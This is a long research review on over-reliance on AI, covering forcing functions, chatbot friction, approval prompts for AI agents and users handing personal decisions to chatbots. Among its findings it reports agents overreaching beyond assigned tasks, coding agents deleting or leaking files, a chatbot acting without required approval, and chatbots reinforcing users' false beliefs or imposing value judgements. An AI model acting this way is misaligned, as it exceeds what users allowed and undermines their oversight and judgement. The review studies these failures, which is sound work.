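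The claim of a trade-off rests on correlations. When the AI was wrong, people who trusted it more and liked the system more did worse. But this could happen even if forcing had no effect on anyone's opinion, because someone who notices that the AI has overlooked the rice will get the question right and also think less of the AI. The individual forcing designs did not differ significantly in ratings or in over-reliance, so none of them stands out as both the most effective and the least liked.

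### People who enjoy effortful thinking

Need for cognition is psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions and split participants into a higher and a lower half. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for plain explanations and the second is for forcing.

| | Higher need for cognition | Lower need for cognition |
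|---|---|---|
| AI's wrong ingredient accepted | 77% → 57% | 50% → 37% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% |
| Best ingredient and replacement when the AI was wrong | 2% → 11% | 3% → 6% |
| Trust | 3.89 → 3.56 | 3.93 → 3.93 |
| Would like to use the system frequently | 3.75 → 3.44 | 3.73 → 3.86 |

The researchers conclude that forcing mostly helps people who enjoy thinking, and so could widen the lead they already had at the task. The evidence is mixed. When the AI was wrong, both halves of the participants became significantly better at picking the right ingredient, with gains of 21 and 17 points. Only the half who enjoy thinking more improved significantly at the full task of choosing the ingredient and its replacement. But the researchers don't report directly testing whether the two halves gained different amounts, and one gain can be significant and the other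 not even when the real effects are similar.

With plain explanations, people with a higher need for cognition accepted the AI's wrong ingredient more often (77% compared with 50%). People with a lower need for cognition picked the right ingredient about as rarely, but were much more likely to pick a different wrong one, so their lower acceptance rate doesn't mean they were better at catching errors.

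The half of participants with a higher need for cognition also trusted the forcing designs significantly less than the plain ones and were less keen to use them, while the other half showed no such drop. So there was a trade-off between reducing over-reliance and being liked, but only among people who enjoy thinking. They may have thought less of the AI because they caught more of its mistakes, or disliked being made to think when they would have done so anyway. Buçinca and colleagues suggest giving stricter forcing designs to people with a lower need for cognition, who might benefit from them without minding.

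### Leaving out part of the explanation

A designer can also try to make people think by giving them a partial explanation and leaving them to work out the rest. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tested this in two experiments. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose connections had different lengths. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one.

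People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, but full explanations worked better still. This fits the checking rule, because if a full explanation lets people check each step of a path, removing steps gives them more work without making errors easier to see. De Jong and colleagues suggest that partial explanations could help in fields such as medical diagnosis, where over-reliance is especially dangerous. Based on their results, though, a doctor would be better off with a full explanation if one is available.

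### Questions about an AI's plan

Many AI tools now write a plan before they carry out a request. A manager who asks for a report on customer reviews might see six steps, such as "group the complaints by theme", followed by a draft based on them. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether forcing functions help people find mistakes in such plans. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft that GPT-4o had written in advance. Three of the plans contained a planted mistake: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps. The drafts followed the plans, including their mistakes.

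People first rated how ready the work was. One group then chose a step of the plan and said what the AI must have assumed when writing it. Another group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. If the feedback on a faulty plan or draft did not identify the mistake, the researchers counted it as over-reliance.

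One of 12 other people interviewed had skimmed a draft without knowing how to start checking it. When asked about assumptions, the participant went back to a step in the plan and realised that the AI seemed to assume it had information that wasn't in the source document.

Over-reliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group, and only the difference between these two groups was significant. The assumptions exercise was not significantly better than clicking "Proceed", although Ghosh and colleagues conclude that it reduced over-reliance most effectively. The comparison may understate the exercise's effect, because even the people who clicked "Proceed" had to rate the work twice and could earn a bonus for good feedback, unlike users of an ordinary writing tool.

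A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between the tasks and between the participants, seems to contradict the first. Adjusted accuracy was 33% for the assumptions exercise, 42% for both exercises, 52% for no exercise and 58% for the what-if exercise, the reverse of the unadjusted order. Adjusted accuracy was also higher on the tasks with planted mistakes, whereas unadjusted accuracy was lower on them. Both reversals would occur if the analysis had counted wrong judgements instead of right ones. In that case, the adjusted figures would favour the assumptions exercise over no exercise. But Ghosh and colleagues report them as accuracy, so the experiment is weak evidence either way.

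They also report that people found the what-if exercise more helpful even though it worked less well. However, the helpfulness ratings for the two exercises did not differ significantly, and in the interviews six people preferred the assumptions exercise while four preferred the what-if exercise. People rated the combination as significantly more helpful than either exercise alone, but it did not significantly reduce over-reliance, and it took more mental effort than the assumptions exercise. A design team that relied on helpfulness ratings would therefore choose the combination without good evidence that it reduces over-reliance.

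### Six kinds of friction in a chatbot

Friction can affect every reply in a conversation with a chatbot. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) asked 24 people to write paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power. Each person wrote with an ordinary chatbot, with no AI, and with six chatbots that each had a different kind of friction. Participants rated their sense of ownership of each paragraph from 1 to 5.

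| | How it worked | Ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | Replied as usual | 2.00 |
| Hold Reveal | Blurred the reply unless the user held down 1, 2, 9 and 0 together | 3.00 |
| User Echo | Asked the user to draft an answer before it replied | 3.04 |
| Timer Lockout | Showed the reply for 15 seconds at a time | 3.21 |
| Less is More | Replied with one sentence | 3.38 |
| Think Multiplier | Required a prompt of at least 20 words and replied with about half as many words as the prompt | 3.92 |
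| Elenchus | Replied only with questions | 4.25 |
| No AI | – | 4.71 |

All six kinds of friction increased workload, writing time and sense of ownership compared with the ordinary chatbot. People took 3.15 minutes on average with the ordinary chatbot and about 6.6 minutes with Think Multiplier, the slowest. After doing some arithmetic to clear their short-term memory, they tried to write down what they remembered of their paragraphs. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored 0.38 for paragraphs written with the ordinary chatbot, 0.78 with Elenchus and 0.88 for those written alone.

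User Echo was the only kind of friction that did not significantly improve recall. It resembles the decide-first design in the meal experiment, but making a first attempt may help less with writing than with choosing ingredients. A user who has picked rice can easily see that the AI picked broccoli, but when the AI builds a drafted opinion into a polished paragraph, the user can use it without reading it closely. Chen and Gero suggest something similar, though they note that User Echo differed from the other designs in several ways.

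People adapted to the friction, sometimes in ways that kept them involved in the writing. With Less is More, one person asked for a thesis, then a claim, then an explanation, then evidence. But with Think Multiplier, one person padded prompts with strings of repeated letters, and another padded them with the model's earlier replies. A third complained of having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words". One person said of Timer Lockout, "I just wrote it myself".

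That may have been sensible. Writing with any kind of friction took longer on average than writing without AI, and people who wrote alone also felt the most ownership and remembered the most. For a short opinion that needs no research, someone who cares about time, ownership or memory might as well write without AI. This wouldn't apply to a subject the writer knows little about. Chen and Gero did not grade the paragraphs, so the AI may have improved them. They also did not measure over-reliance, so the results show how involved people felt and what they remembered, but not whether they caught more mistakes.

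### Showing writers how much they have borrowed

A gentler approach lets people write as they like but shows them how much they are taking from the AI. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, began by measuring how much writers borrow. They gave 47 people two writing tasks about a short story, with an AI suggestion for one of the tasks. They then compared every response with the suggestion for that task. They included responses from people who hadn't seen the suggestion, because two people writing about the same story will share some words anyway.

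In the analytical task, the suggestion was a complete answer. People who saw it used more of its vocabulary (an overlap of 0.128 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.104 for those who did not see it) and matched its structure and its positive or negative tone more closely. In the creative task, the suggestion was a list of key points, and only the match in tone increased significantly. People may therefore borrow less from an outline than from finished prose, although the two tasks also differed in other ways.

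Welzel and Vincent then built an editor with bars that show, as people type, how similar their text is to AI passages they have pasted in. Four students tried it while thinking aloud. One watched a bar jump after pasting in some AI text, and another tried to make the bars "go lower, like down, down". A third concluded from the bars that there was room to use more of the AI's text.

A study of four people is too small to show whether the bars improve writing. Like the editing score in the PaperTrail experiment, similarity is also a poor measure of over-reliance, because it doesn't reflect whether the borrowed text is correct. The researchers acknowledge this and describe what they measured as adoption. The bars are better suited to students who want to write in their own voice than to those who want to avoid mistakes.

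### Saving friction for doubtful or costly cases

A common objection to friction is that people will stop using a tool that makes them work harder. Buçinca and colleagues expect that forcing functions could make systems less popular. But their participants spent about 15 minutes on the study, and Chen and Gero's spent about an hour, so neither experiment tested whether people would still be using the tool after a month.

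In the meal experiment, people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing, 56% with plain explanations and 42% without AI. If forcing drove more than about 7% of users to work without AI, its 1-point advantage over plain explanations would disappear. However, people liked the forcing designs better than having no AI, so they might be more likely to switch to a rival product with no friction than to give up on AI.

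Buçinca and colleagues propose using the most effective forcing functions only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. The system would have to predict those cases, perhaps from the AI's uncertainty and the user's need for cognition. The researchers did not test this.

Suppose an AI system processes 1,000 insurance claims and gets 100 wrong. As in the meal experiment, clerks accept 64% of the wrong decisions without forcing and 48% with it. Each forcing step takes 20 seconds. The insurer could use forcing on every claim or only on the 200 claims the system is least sure about, which contain 50 of the 100 errors.

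| | No forcing | Forcing on all claims | Forcing on 200 doubtful claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on forcing | 0 | 5 h 33 min | 1 h 7 min |
| Wrong decisions accepted | 64 | 48 | 56 |

Targeting gives half the benefit in a fifth of the time, but only because the doubtful claims contain so many of the errors. In 200 claims picked at random, there would be about 20 errors, and forcing would prevent only about 3 wrong decisions. Targeting can also backfire if clerks take the lack of a forcing step as a sign that a claim is safe. If they accepted 80% instead of 64% of the errors in the other 800 claims, the total would be 64 wrong decisions, the same as with no forcing.

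Experiments with targeted displays are only indirect evidence about targeted forcing, because none of the displays made people stop and reason. Red marks raised accuracy in the car-buying experiment, where the researchers had made sure that the marks fell on the errors. Bansal and colleagues' arguments for a second answer did not significantly raise accuracy. In the meal experiment, stating the AI's confidence when it was unsure made no significant difference.

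Designers can also let users decide when they want friction. Many of Chen and Gero's participants wanted a chatbot that could switch between asking questions and giving direct help. One person who already knew what to argue found Elenchus frustrating because it asked questions instead of giving supporting facts. Chen and Gero point to ChatGPT's Study Mode, an optional setting from 2025 that takes people through a problem step by step. An optional setting annoys fewer people, but those who rely on AI too much may be the least likely to turn it on.

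It is often easier to predict which errors would do serious harm than which answers are wrong. A hospital may not know which of an AI's suggested doses are mistaken, but it knows which drugs are dangerous in slightly too large a dose, and it could ask doctors to enter their own dose first for those drugs alone. People do some of this targeting themselves, since Vasconcelos and colleagues' participants accepted fewer wrong exits when they had more money at stake. But a clerk who wrongly rejects a claim may lose nothing, so an insurer that cares about its customers has reason to require a forcing step before large rejections, even if its clerks would prefer to skip it. Approval prompts, which ask a user to allow an AI agent's next action, are likewise most valuable before actions that are hard to undo.

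## Automatic action or user approval in AI agents

An AI agent can send email, spend money or run code, so it may act on its own mistake before anyone has seen it, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer usually does no harm until someone acts on it. The agent's designer therefore has to decide which actions need the user's approval.

Most agents work in a loop. A language model reads the user's request and writes out a proposed action in a fixed format, such as "send email" with a recipient and a message. A separate program carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next one. Because the model only proposes, the program can do any of three things with a proposal:

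1. Carry it out at once.
2. Show the user an approval prompt and wait for an answer.
3. Apply a rule that someone set earlier, such as "never delete files".

Most agent products combine more than one form of user control. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 products as of April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent worked, 16 let users limit the folders or services the agent could reach, and 14 let users write rules for its behaviour.

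Automatic action seems to save users effort, and approval seems to give them control. Having control differs from feeling in control and from exercising control well. Users have control if their decision settles whether an action happens, and feel in control if they believe it does. They exercise control well if they allow the actions they want and stop the others. Someone who clicks "Allow" on every prompt has control and may feel in control, but exercises it badly.

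People can also feel in control when they are not. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. For each permission, the Claude chatbot offered the settings "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". It once created an email draft without asking even though "Needs approval" was selected, and a technical log showed that the system had marked the action as not requiring approval.

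### One confirmation in a travel chatbot

*Balancing automation and control* (Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether asking for confirmation changes what people think of an agent. Employed adults in Germany role-played requesting a business trip through a chatbot. One version submitted the request as soon as it had enough information, and the other listed the details and waited for the user to confirm them. Participants then rated the chatbot for trust, autonomy, transparency, ease of use and usefulness.

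The ratings did not show a clear trade-off, in which confirmation would raise trust, autonomy and transparency but lower ease of use. The versions with and without confirmation did not differ significantly on any of the five measures. The difference was barely significant when the researchers tested all five together (p = 0.047).

A combined test can detect a pattern too weak to show up on any single measure. People who rated the chatbot highly on one measure tended to rate it highly on the others, so if confirmation made it seem slightly more transparent but slightly harder to use, that combination would be more surprising than either change alone. A small trade-off could therefore have produced this result, but so could other patterns. The paper's tables give no average ratings for the two versions, so we can't tell which one people rated higher on each measure.

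The combined result is also fragile. It is only just significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, and the researchers removed 20 people with unusual ratings before the analysis, so a slightly different exclusion rule might have made it nonsignificant. The paper also describes its sample inconsistently, with 451 participants aged 18 to 65 in the abstract but 462, the oldest aged 78, in the analysis.

With about 230 people in each group, the experiment would probably have detected a large effect, though it could have missed small ones. It is therefore evidence against the idea that a single confirmation greatly reassures or annoys people. We can learn little from it about agents that ask for approval dozens of times a day. Hennekeuser and colleagues also measured opinions, not errors. A confirmation step that helped people notice a wrong date could be worth having even if it didn't change their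 ratings.

### Why people stop reading prompts

Coding agents write and run software on the user's computer, often asking for permission as they work. Wang and colleagues note that a single request to reorganise a program's login code can produce dozens of prompts, one for each file change or command. After seeing many prompts, users can start approving them without reading them, a habit called approval fatigue. Like a cognitive forcing function, an approval prompt interrupts the user, but clicking "Allow" takes no reasoning. The checking rule may explain this habit. After many prompts for harmless actions, the next one no longer seems worth reading, especially if the prompts are hard to understand.

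In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about their agents and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. About a third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reviewing requests defeats the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". But more than three-quarters of respondents said they took more care over requests to change or delete files or to gain extra privileges. Respondents described their own habits, so careful reading is probably less common than they reported.

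Salerno and colleagues report that Anthropic found users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the requests were harmful, though it is often taken as a sign of fatigue. If 50 of 1,000 requests are harmful, a careful user might approve 925 of the harmless requests and 5 of the harmful ones. A user who approves 93% of requests at random would approve about 883 harmless ones and 47 harmful ones. Both have the same approval rate, but the careful user stops 45 harmful actions and the other stops about three.

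*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of harm. It covers 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that had damaged, deleted or leaked files or had a flaw that could let this happen. The user's review of the agent's actions was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, typically to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action. For example, a prompt may show only a script's name and not what the script will do to the user's files.

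Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover the files, 40% described a loss that was at least partly permanent. But people post about disasters and not about the prompts that prevented them, so the reports can't show how often approval fails. They do show two ways it fails. Some users had switched approval off, and fewer prompts might have persuaded some of them to leave it on. Others were still reading the prompts, and clearer wording might have helped them.

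### Standing rules and automated review

Designers have proposed several remedies, which differ in how much they ask of the user and in which errors they can catch.

| Remedy | What the user has to do | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Reusable rules | Set each rule once, then answer any remaining prompts | Actions of a kind the user has ruled out |
| Automated review | Answer only the prompts that a second AI model passes on | Actions that the second model finds doubtful |
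| Prompts that show consequences | Read a longer prompt for each action | Actions that look harmless out of context |
| Approving a plan | Read one plan before the work starts | Wrong or missing steps |
| Approving the finished work | Read one list of changes at the end | Changes that the user can still undo |

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared the first two remedies with approving every action. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and seven were overreach, or actions beyond those tasks. For example, the agent tried to buy a $25 airport lounge pass and read the user's private messages.

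One group of users approved or denied every action. For a second group, an AI model reviewed the actions and passed the doubtful ones to the user. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Automated review | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
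| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when the agent asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, people using them blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action, and 14.5 points less than people with automated review. The second difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules also did not reliably save time. Yan recruited some of the rules group later than the others, but the gap was at least as large among people who joined in the first, fully randomised round.

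The main reason is that people rarely used the rules to decide anything. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they were prompted for most decisions, and they approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Users approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, and "allow" rules let through only the other 15.

People who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, so those who saw prompts may have been more permissive. This could help explain the high approval rate, but not the low share of overreach blocked, because that share includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Perhaps people who had set rules felt they had already dealt with the risk, though the experiment can't show this.

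Automated review failed at a different point, when users decided which actions to approve. The AI reviewer sent users all seven overreach actions and only three of the necessary ones, which is about as well as such a filter could do, but users approved almost half of the overreach. The prompts had the same wording in all three groups, and a user could easily have judged the lounge pass by whether it seemed like a good idea rather than whether it was part of the task.

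Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which counted as overreach because the instructions hadn't mentioned it. But Yan had also asked people before the simulation how the agent should handle particular actions, and people in the rules group later approved 24 of 56 overreach actions that they had said it should never take. They may have had good reasons to change their minds, or they may have found it easier to approve a specific request than a general one.

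People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, with no reliable differences between the designs, even though one design let through more overreach than the others.

The people who saw the most prompts also blocked the most overreach, which complicates the simplest account of approval fatigue. But eighteen prompts in a session of about 11 minutes are probably too few to wear anyone down, and none of the money or messages were real. Someone who has used an agent for months might respond differently.

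Rules would probably work less well in a real product, which has to work out each action's category, than in the simulation, where Yan had classified the actions by hand. In a separate test, an AI model classified software tools from their names and descriptions. A "never" rule based on its labels failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked, and wrongly blocked 4% of the others.

### Prompts that show consequences

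Suppose a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks for permission to send the auditor a file called "report". The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, but the file contains the full invoices. A prompt that shows only the recipient and the file name gives the user no reason to refuse.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four approval prompts for cases where an action is allowed on its own but completes a workflow the user has forbidden. Eighty volunteers each used one of the prompts to make 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions. The first prompt briefly described the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The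 fourth gave the same facts as the third but summarized them in a statement of the consequence, for example that the agent had built a file from the full invoices and was about to send it to an auditor.

The last column is the discrimination score from earlier, calculated here from the results as the share of legitimate requests approved minus the share of unsafe requests approved.

| | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision | Discrimination (points) |
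|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 37 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 47 |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 55 |
| Consequence statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 62 |

The consequence statement more than halved unsafe approvals compared with the short description, but people took twice as long to decide, reported a much higher workload and turned down slightly more legitimate requests. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information.

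Comparing the log with the consequence statement isolates the effect of organising that information. People decided faster with the statement and approved fewer unsafe requests. However, each group had only 20 people, and the adjusted rate of unsafe approvals could plausibly be anywhere from 20 points lower to 4 points higher with the statement. When the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either design.

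Real agents make far fewer unsafe requests than the agent in this experiment. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are unsafe, and people approve them at the measured rates. They would approve 5 or 6 of the unsafe requests with the short description and 2 or 3 with the consequence statement. The consequence statement would therefore prevent about three mistakes, but users would spend almost five more hours reading and wrongly refuse about 58 more legitimate requests. People would probably also pay less attention if only one request in a hundred were unsafe. Long prompts therefore make more sense for a few important actions than for all of them.

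Hossain and colleagues also tried letting the software behind the consequence statements block actions by itself. In tests with two small language models, this reduced unsafe actions carried out from 110 to 13 in 240 attempts, while legitimate tasks completed fell from 214 to 206. It required no effort from users, but it depended on a complete record of what the agent had done. When the record was incomplete, the software missed more violations and blocked more legitimate work. The researchers suggest letting the software handle clear cases and asking the user only when the record is incomplete.

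### Approving a plan or the finished work

Users can also review many actions at once. If an agent writes a plan before it starts, the user can correct a misunderstanding while that is still easy. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied this with 248 people and six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied how much people took part in the planning and the execution.

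Taking part in an agent's work helped people repair poor plans and fix mistakes in carrying them out, which could improve the results. But it did not align their trust with the agent's performance. He and colleagues think plausible plans may have misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. Taking part was also mentally demanding and made people less confident in their decisions. On some tasks, their changes made the plan worse.

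An agent can also take a wrong action while following a sensible plan. "Pay the credit card bill" is a reasonable step whether the agent pays $80 or $800. If the user approves the plan, the agent can therefore skip the prompts for routine steps, but the user still needs to see the amount before the payment. People seem to want these intermediate checks. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which the 48 participants preferred confirming steps along the way to confirming only at the end, when an early mistake may already have spoiled the later work.

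Reviewing an agent's work only at the end is safer if nothing is final until then. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts them. The user sees which files the agent changed, added or deleted, instead of a series of commands. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with the usual approach and interrupted the user less. On 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents detected and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes still awaited the user's decision.

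In terms of the checking rule, the ability to undo changes reduces the loss from a mistake, and a list of the actual changes makes mistakes easier to find. These safeguards work only for actions that the computer can hold back or reverse. A leaked password can't be made secret again, so YoloFS still asks for approval before the agent reads sensitive files. Users also can't take back most sent emails or completed payments.

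The user also has to read the list carefully, which can become as tedious as answering prompts. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with statistics students. Each tutor had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their feedback had any effect.

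The researchers made six changes to the interface near the end of the study. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review made the work more stimulating, and a feature for sharing with other tutors gave them a sense of community. The tutors still doubted that their feedback mattered, and the lecturer had used it to update the assistant only once. The study was small and looked at how tutors experienced the work, so it doesn't show whether they caught more problems. But it suggests that a better interface can't keep people interested in reviewing if nothing happens as a result.

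### When an interruption is worthwhile

Hennekeuser and colleagues recommend that agents act automatically on routine, low-risk tasks but ask the user to confirm tasks such as transferring money or sharing health data. Their experiment had only one task, so it didn't test this advice, but the checking rule supports it.

Suppose an AI travel assistant makes a mistake in 1% of its actions. Its user takes 16 seconds to answer an approval prompt, which costs about 8 cents at the shop owner's rate of $18 an hour. The user catches 45% of mistakes, as people did with the short description in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. For a $600 flight that the user can't cancel, a prompt prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 0.45 × $600 = $2.70. For a draft itinerary that would take a dollar's worth of time to correct, it prevents an average loss of less than half a cent. The assistant should therefore ask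 before booking the flight but save the draft without asking.

An unnecessary prompt may cost more than the 8 cents, because it can lead the user to stop reading prompts. If frequent prompts about drafts lowered the share of mistakes that the user catches from 45% to 20%, the prompt about the flight would prevent an average loss of only $1.20 per booking, $1.50 less than before.

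## Immediate help and the user's own judgement and skill

The experiments so far mostly counted errors, such as wrong answers people accepted or harmful actions they approved. But even help without errors can reduce a person's autonomy, and it may affect only their decisions, only their views or only their skills.

An accountant who lets a chatbot choose which city she moves to has not made that decision herself, but she keeps her professional skills and her own opinions. A student who accepts slanted AI suggestions while writing an essay still decides what goes into every sentence and could write one unaided, but he may adopt an opinion from the suggestions. A programmer may use AI-written code to build exactly the program he wants and then be unable to repair it alone.

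### Handing over a decision on purpose

When people hand over a decision on purpose, it is hardest to say whether they have decided for themselves. Suppose a woman has two job offers. She tells a chatbot what matters to her, asks it to pick one, and resolves to accept its choice. Nobody has pressured or misled her.

On one view, her autonomy is intact because she chose to delegate, as people do when they follow a doctor's advice, and she can change her mind until she signs the contract. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Who's in Charge?* that deference is not a problem in itself. On their account, it becomes one if it leaves her with false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really hers, or a job that conflicts with her values.

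On the opposite view, she has freely given up some autonomy, much as a smoker can freely choose to damage their lungs. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. Whether to change career has no agreed right answer. It depends on a person's values and changing circumstances, so they may need to return to the question many times, and a confident, specific reply can end that process early. The paper also suggests that people who regularly hand over such questions may lose the ability to work through them, though it did not measure this.

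Defenders of the handover care that the woman had the final say, while critics object that the chatbot did the thinking. If autonomy is an ability, handing over one decision barely affects it, since people don't lose an ability by not using it for a day. A habit of handing over decisions could do more damage. The final say also protects the woman only if she would notice that the chatbot had picked the wrong job for her, and noticing takes some of the same thinking. It therefore matters how often people hand over decisions and whether they know how often they do.

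### Chatbots as authorities on personal questions

Cheng, Lam and colleagues measured how often people use a chatbot as an oracle, meaning that they want it to settle a personal question, not just help them settle it. An AI model sorted more than 68,000 prompts from two public collections into nine categories. On a test sample, its choices matched those of each of two human experts more than 70% of the time. The examples in the table are invented, and the last column gives the share of each kind of personal request that treats the chatbot as an oracle.

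| Task | Oracle request | Request for help | Oracle share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding people | Is my sister angry with me? | What might explain her silence? | Over 90% |
| Judging right and wrong | Was I wrong to miss her wedding? | How might people see it differently? | Over 90% |
| Choosing what to do | Should I visit her? | What are my options? | 44–45% |
| Expressing oneself | Write her an apology. | Make my apology shorter. | 52–56% |

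The figures above 90% partly reflect how people talk. Someone who types "Is my sister angry with me?" may want to hear several possibilities, and few people would phrase the question any other way. The researchers also couldn't see whether anyone followed the answers.

To study change over time, the researchers recruited 52 people who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters and who donated an analysis of their chat histories, covering 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026. Among each person's personal requests, the odds that a request was an oracle request rose by about 40% a year. If half of someone's personal requests were oracle requests, about 58% would be a year later. Oracle requests stayed at a roughly constant share of all messages, but people sent twice as many messages each year, so the number of oracle requests more than doubled annually.

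Before seeing the analysis, only 12 of the 52 people correctly named their most frequent kind of request. When oracle requests were among a person's three most common kinds, that person ranked them near the bottom or left them out 49% of the time. For requests for help, the figure was 19%.

Many were unhappy with what they saw. When asked afterwards how their AI use compared with their ideal, 23 said they used it more than they would like, 25 said about the right amount and 4 said less. Asked for one change they would make, 19 said they intended to make fewer oracle requests. One person asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" Another had noticed that they turned to AI for decisions when stressed and went back to working things out alone when life calmed down.

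The presentation of the results may have encouraged this reaction. The charts labelled the two kinds of use "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and few people would be proud of a high score on the first. Participants answered the question about ideal use only after seeing the charts, and the researchers did not check whether anyone later changed their habits. Still, only 6 of the 52 said they would prefer an AI system that leaned towards telling them what to do, while 24 wanted an even balance and 22 preferred help reaching their own conclusion.

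People may also defer more to a chatbot than to another person. In an experiment with 520 people who each discussed a personal decision, 20% of messages were oracle requests when the partner was labelled as an AI and 11% when it was labelled as a human. Both partners were AI models, but the "human" one was told to behave like a person, so its replies may have discouraged such requests as much as the label did.

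### Conversations that could distort the user's judgement

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, looked for more serious cases in 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week of December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical discussions, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three risks.

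One risk was that the user would form false beliefs, for example when the chatbot agreed that relatives were spying on them. Another was that the user would adopt the chatbot's value judgements, as when it called a partner "toxic" and told the user to leave. The last was that the user would hand over actions that ought to express their own values. Some users asked the chatbot to write every message in a courtship and apparently sent what it wrote word for word.

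The most common severe risk was of false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two severe risks each appeared in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use.

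These rates are rough. The larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale "moderate" is within one level of both "mild" and "severe". Small errors also matter because severe cases are rare. If the model wrongly rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, these errors would make up 0.05% of all conversations, about two-thirds of the measured rate for false beliefs.

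The researchers also searched for signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% the user seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a message the chatbot wrote and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot.

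Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs, possibly because they still held them. The share was well below average when users had apparently acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own.

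The ratings don't show that people like such conversations at first and regret them later, because the researchers did not ask anyone to rate a conversation again. The low ratings came from a different set of conversations, which were often included because they contained expressions of regret. The ratings also came only from people who chose to give them, and they don't show what the same people would have thought of a reply that left the judgement to them.

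Cheng, Lam and colleagues tested that comparison more directly. They retrained small models to give fewer verdicts, then had 198 people compare replies from before and after the retraining. People chose the reply with fewer verdicts 46% of the time when asked which they preferred, and 53% when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation. The second figure is not clearly different from an even split. People therefore slightly preferred immediate verdicts, but the preference depended on which question they were answering.

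### Suggestions that change opinions

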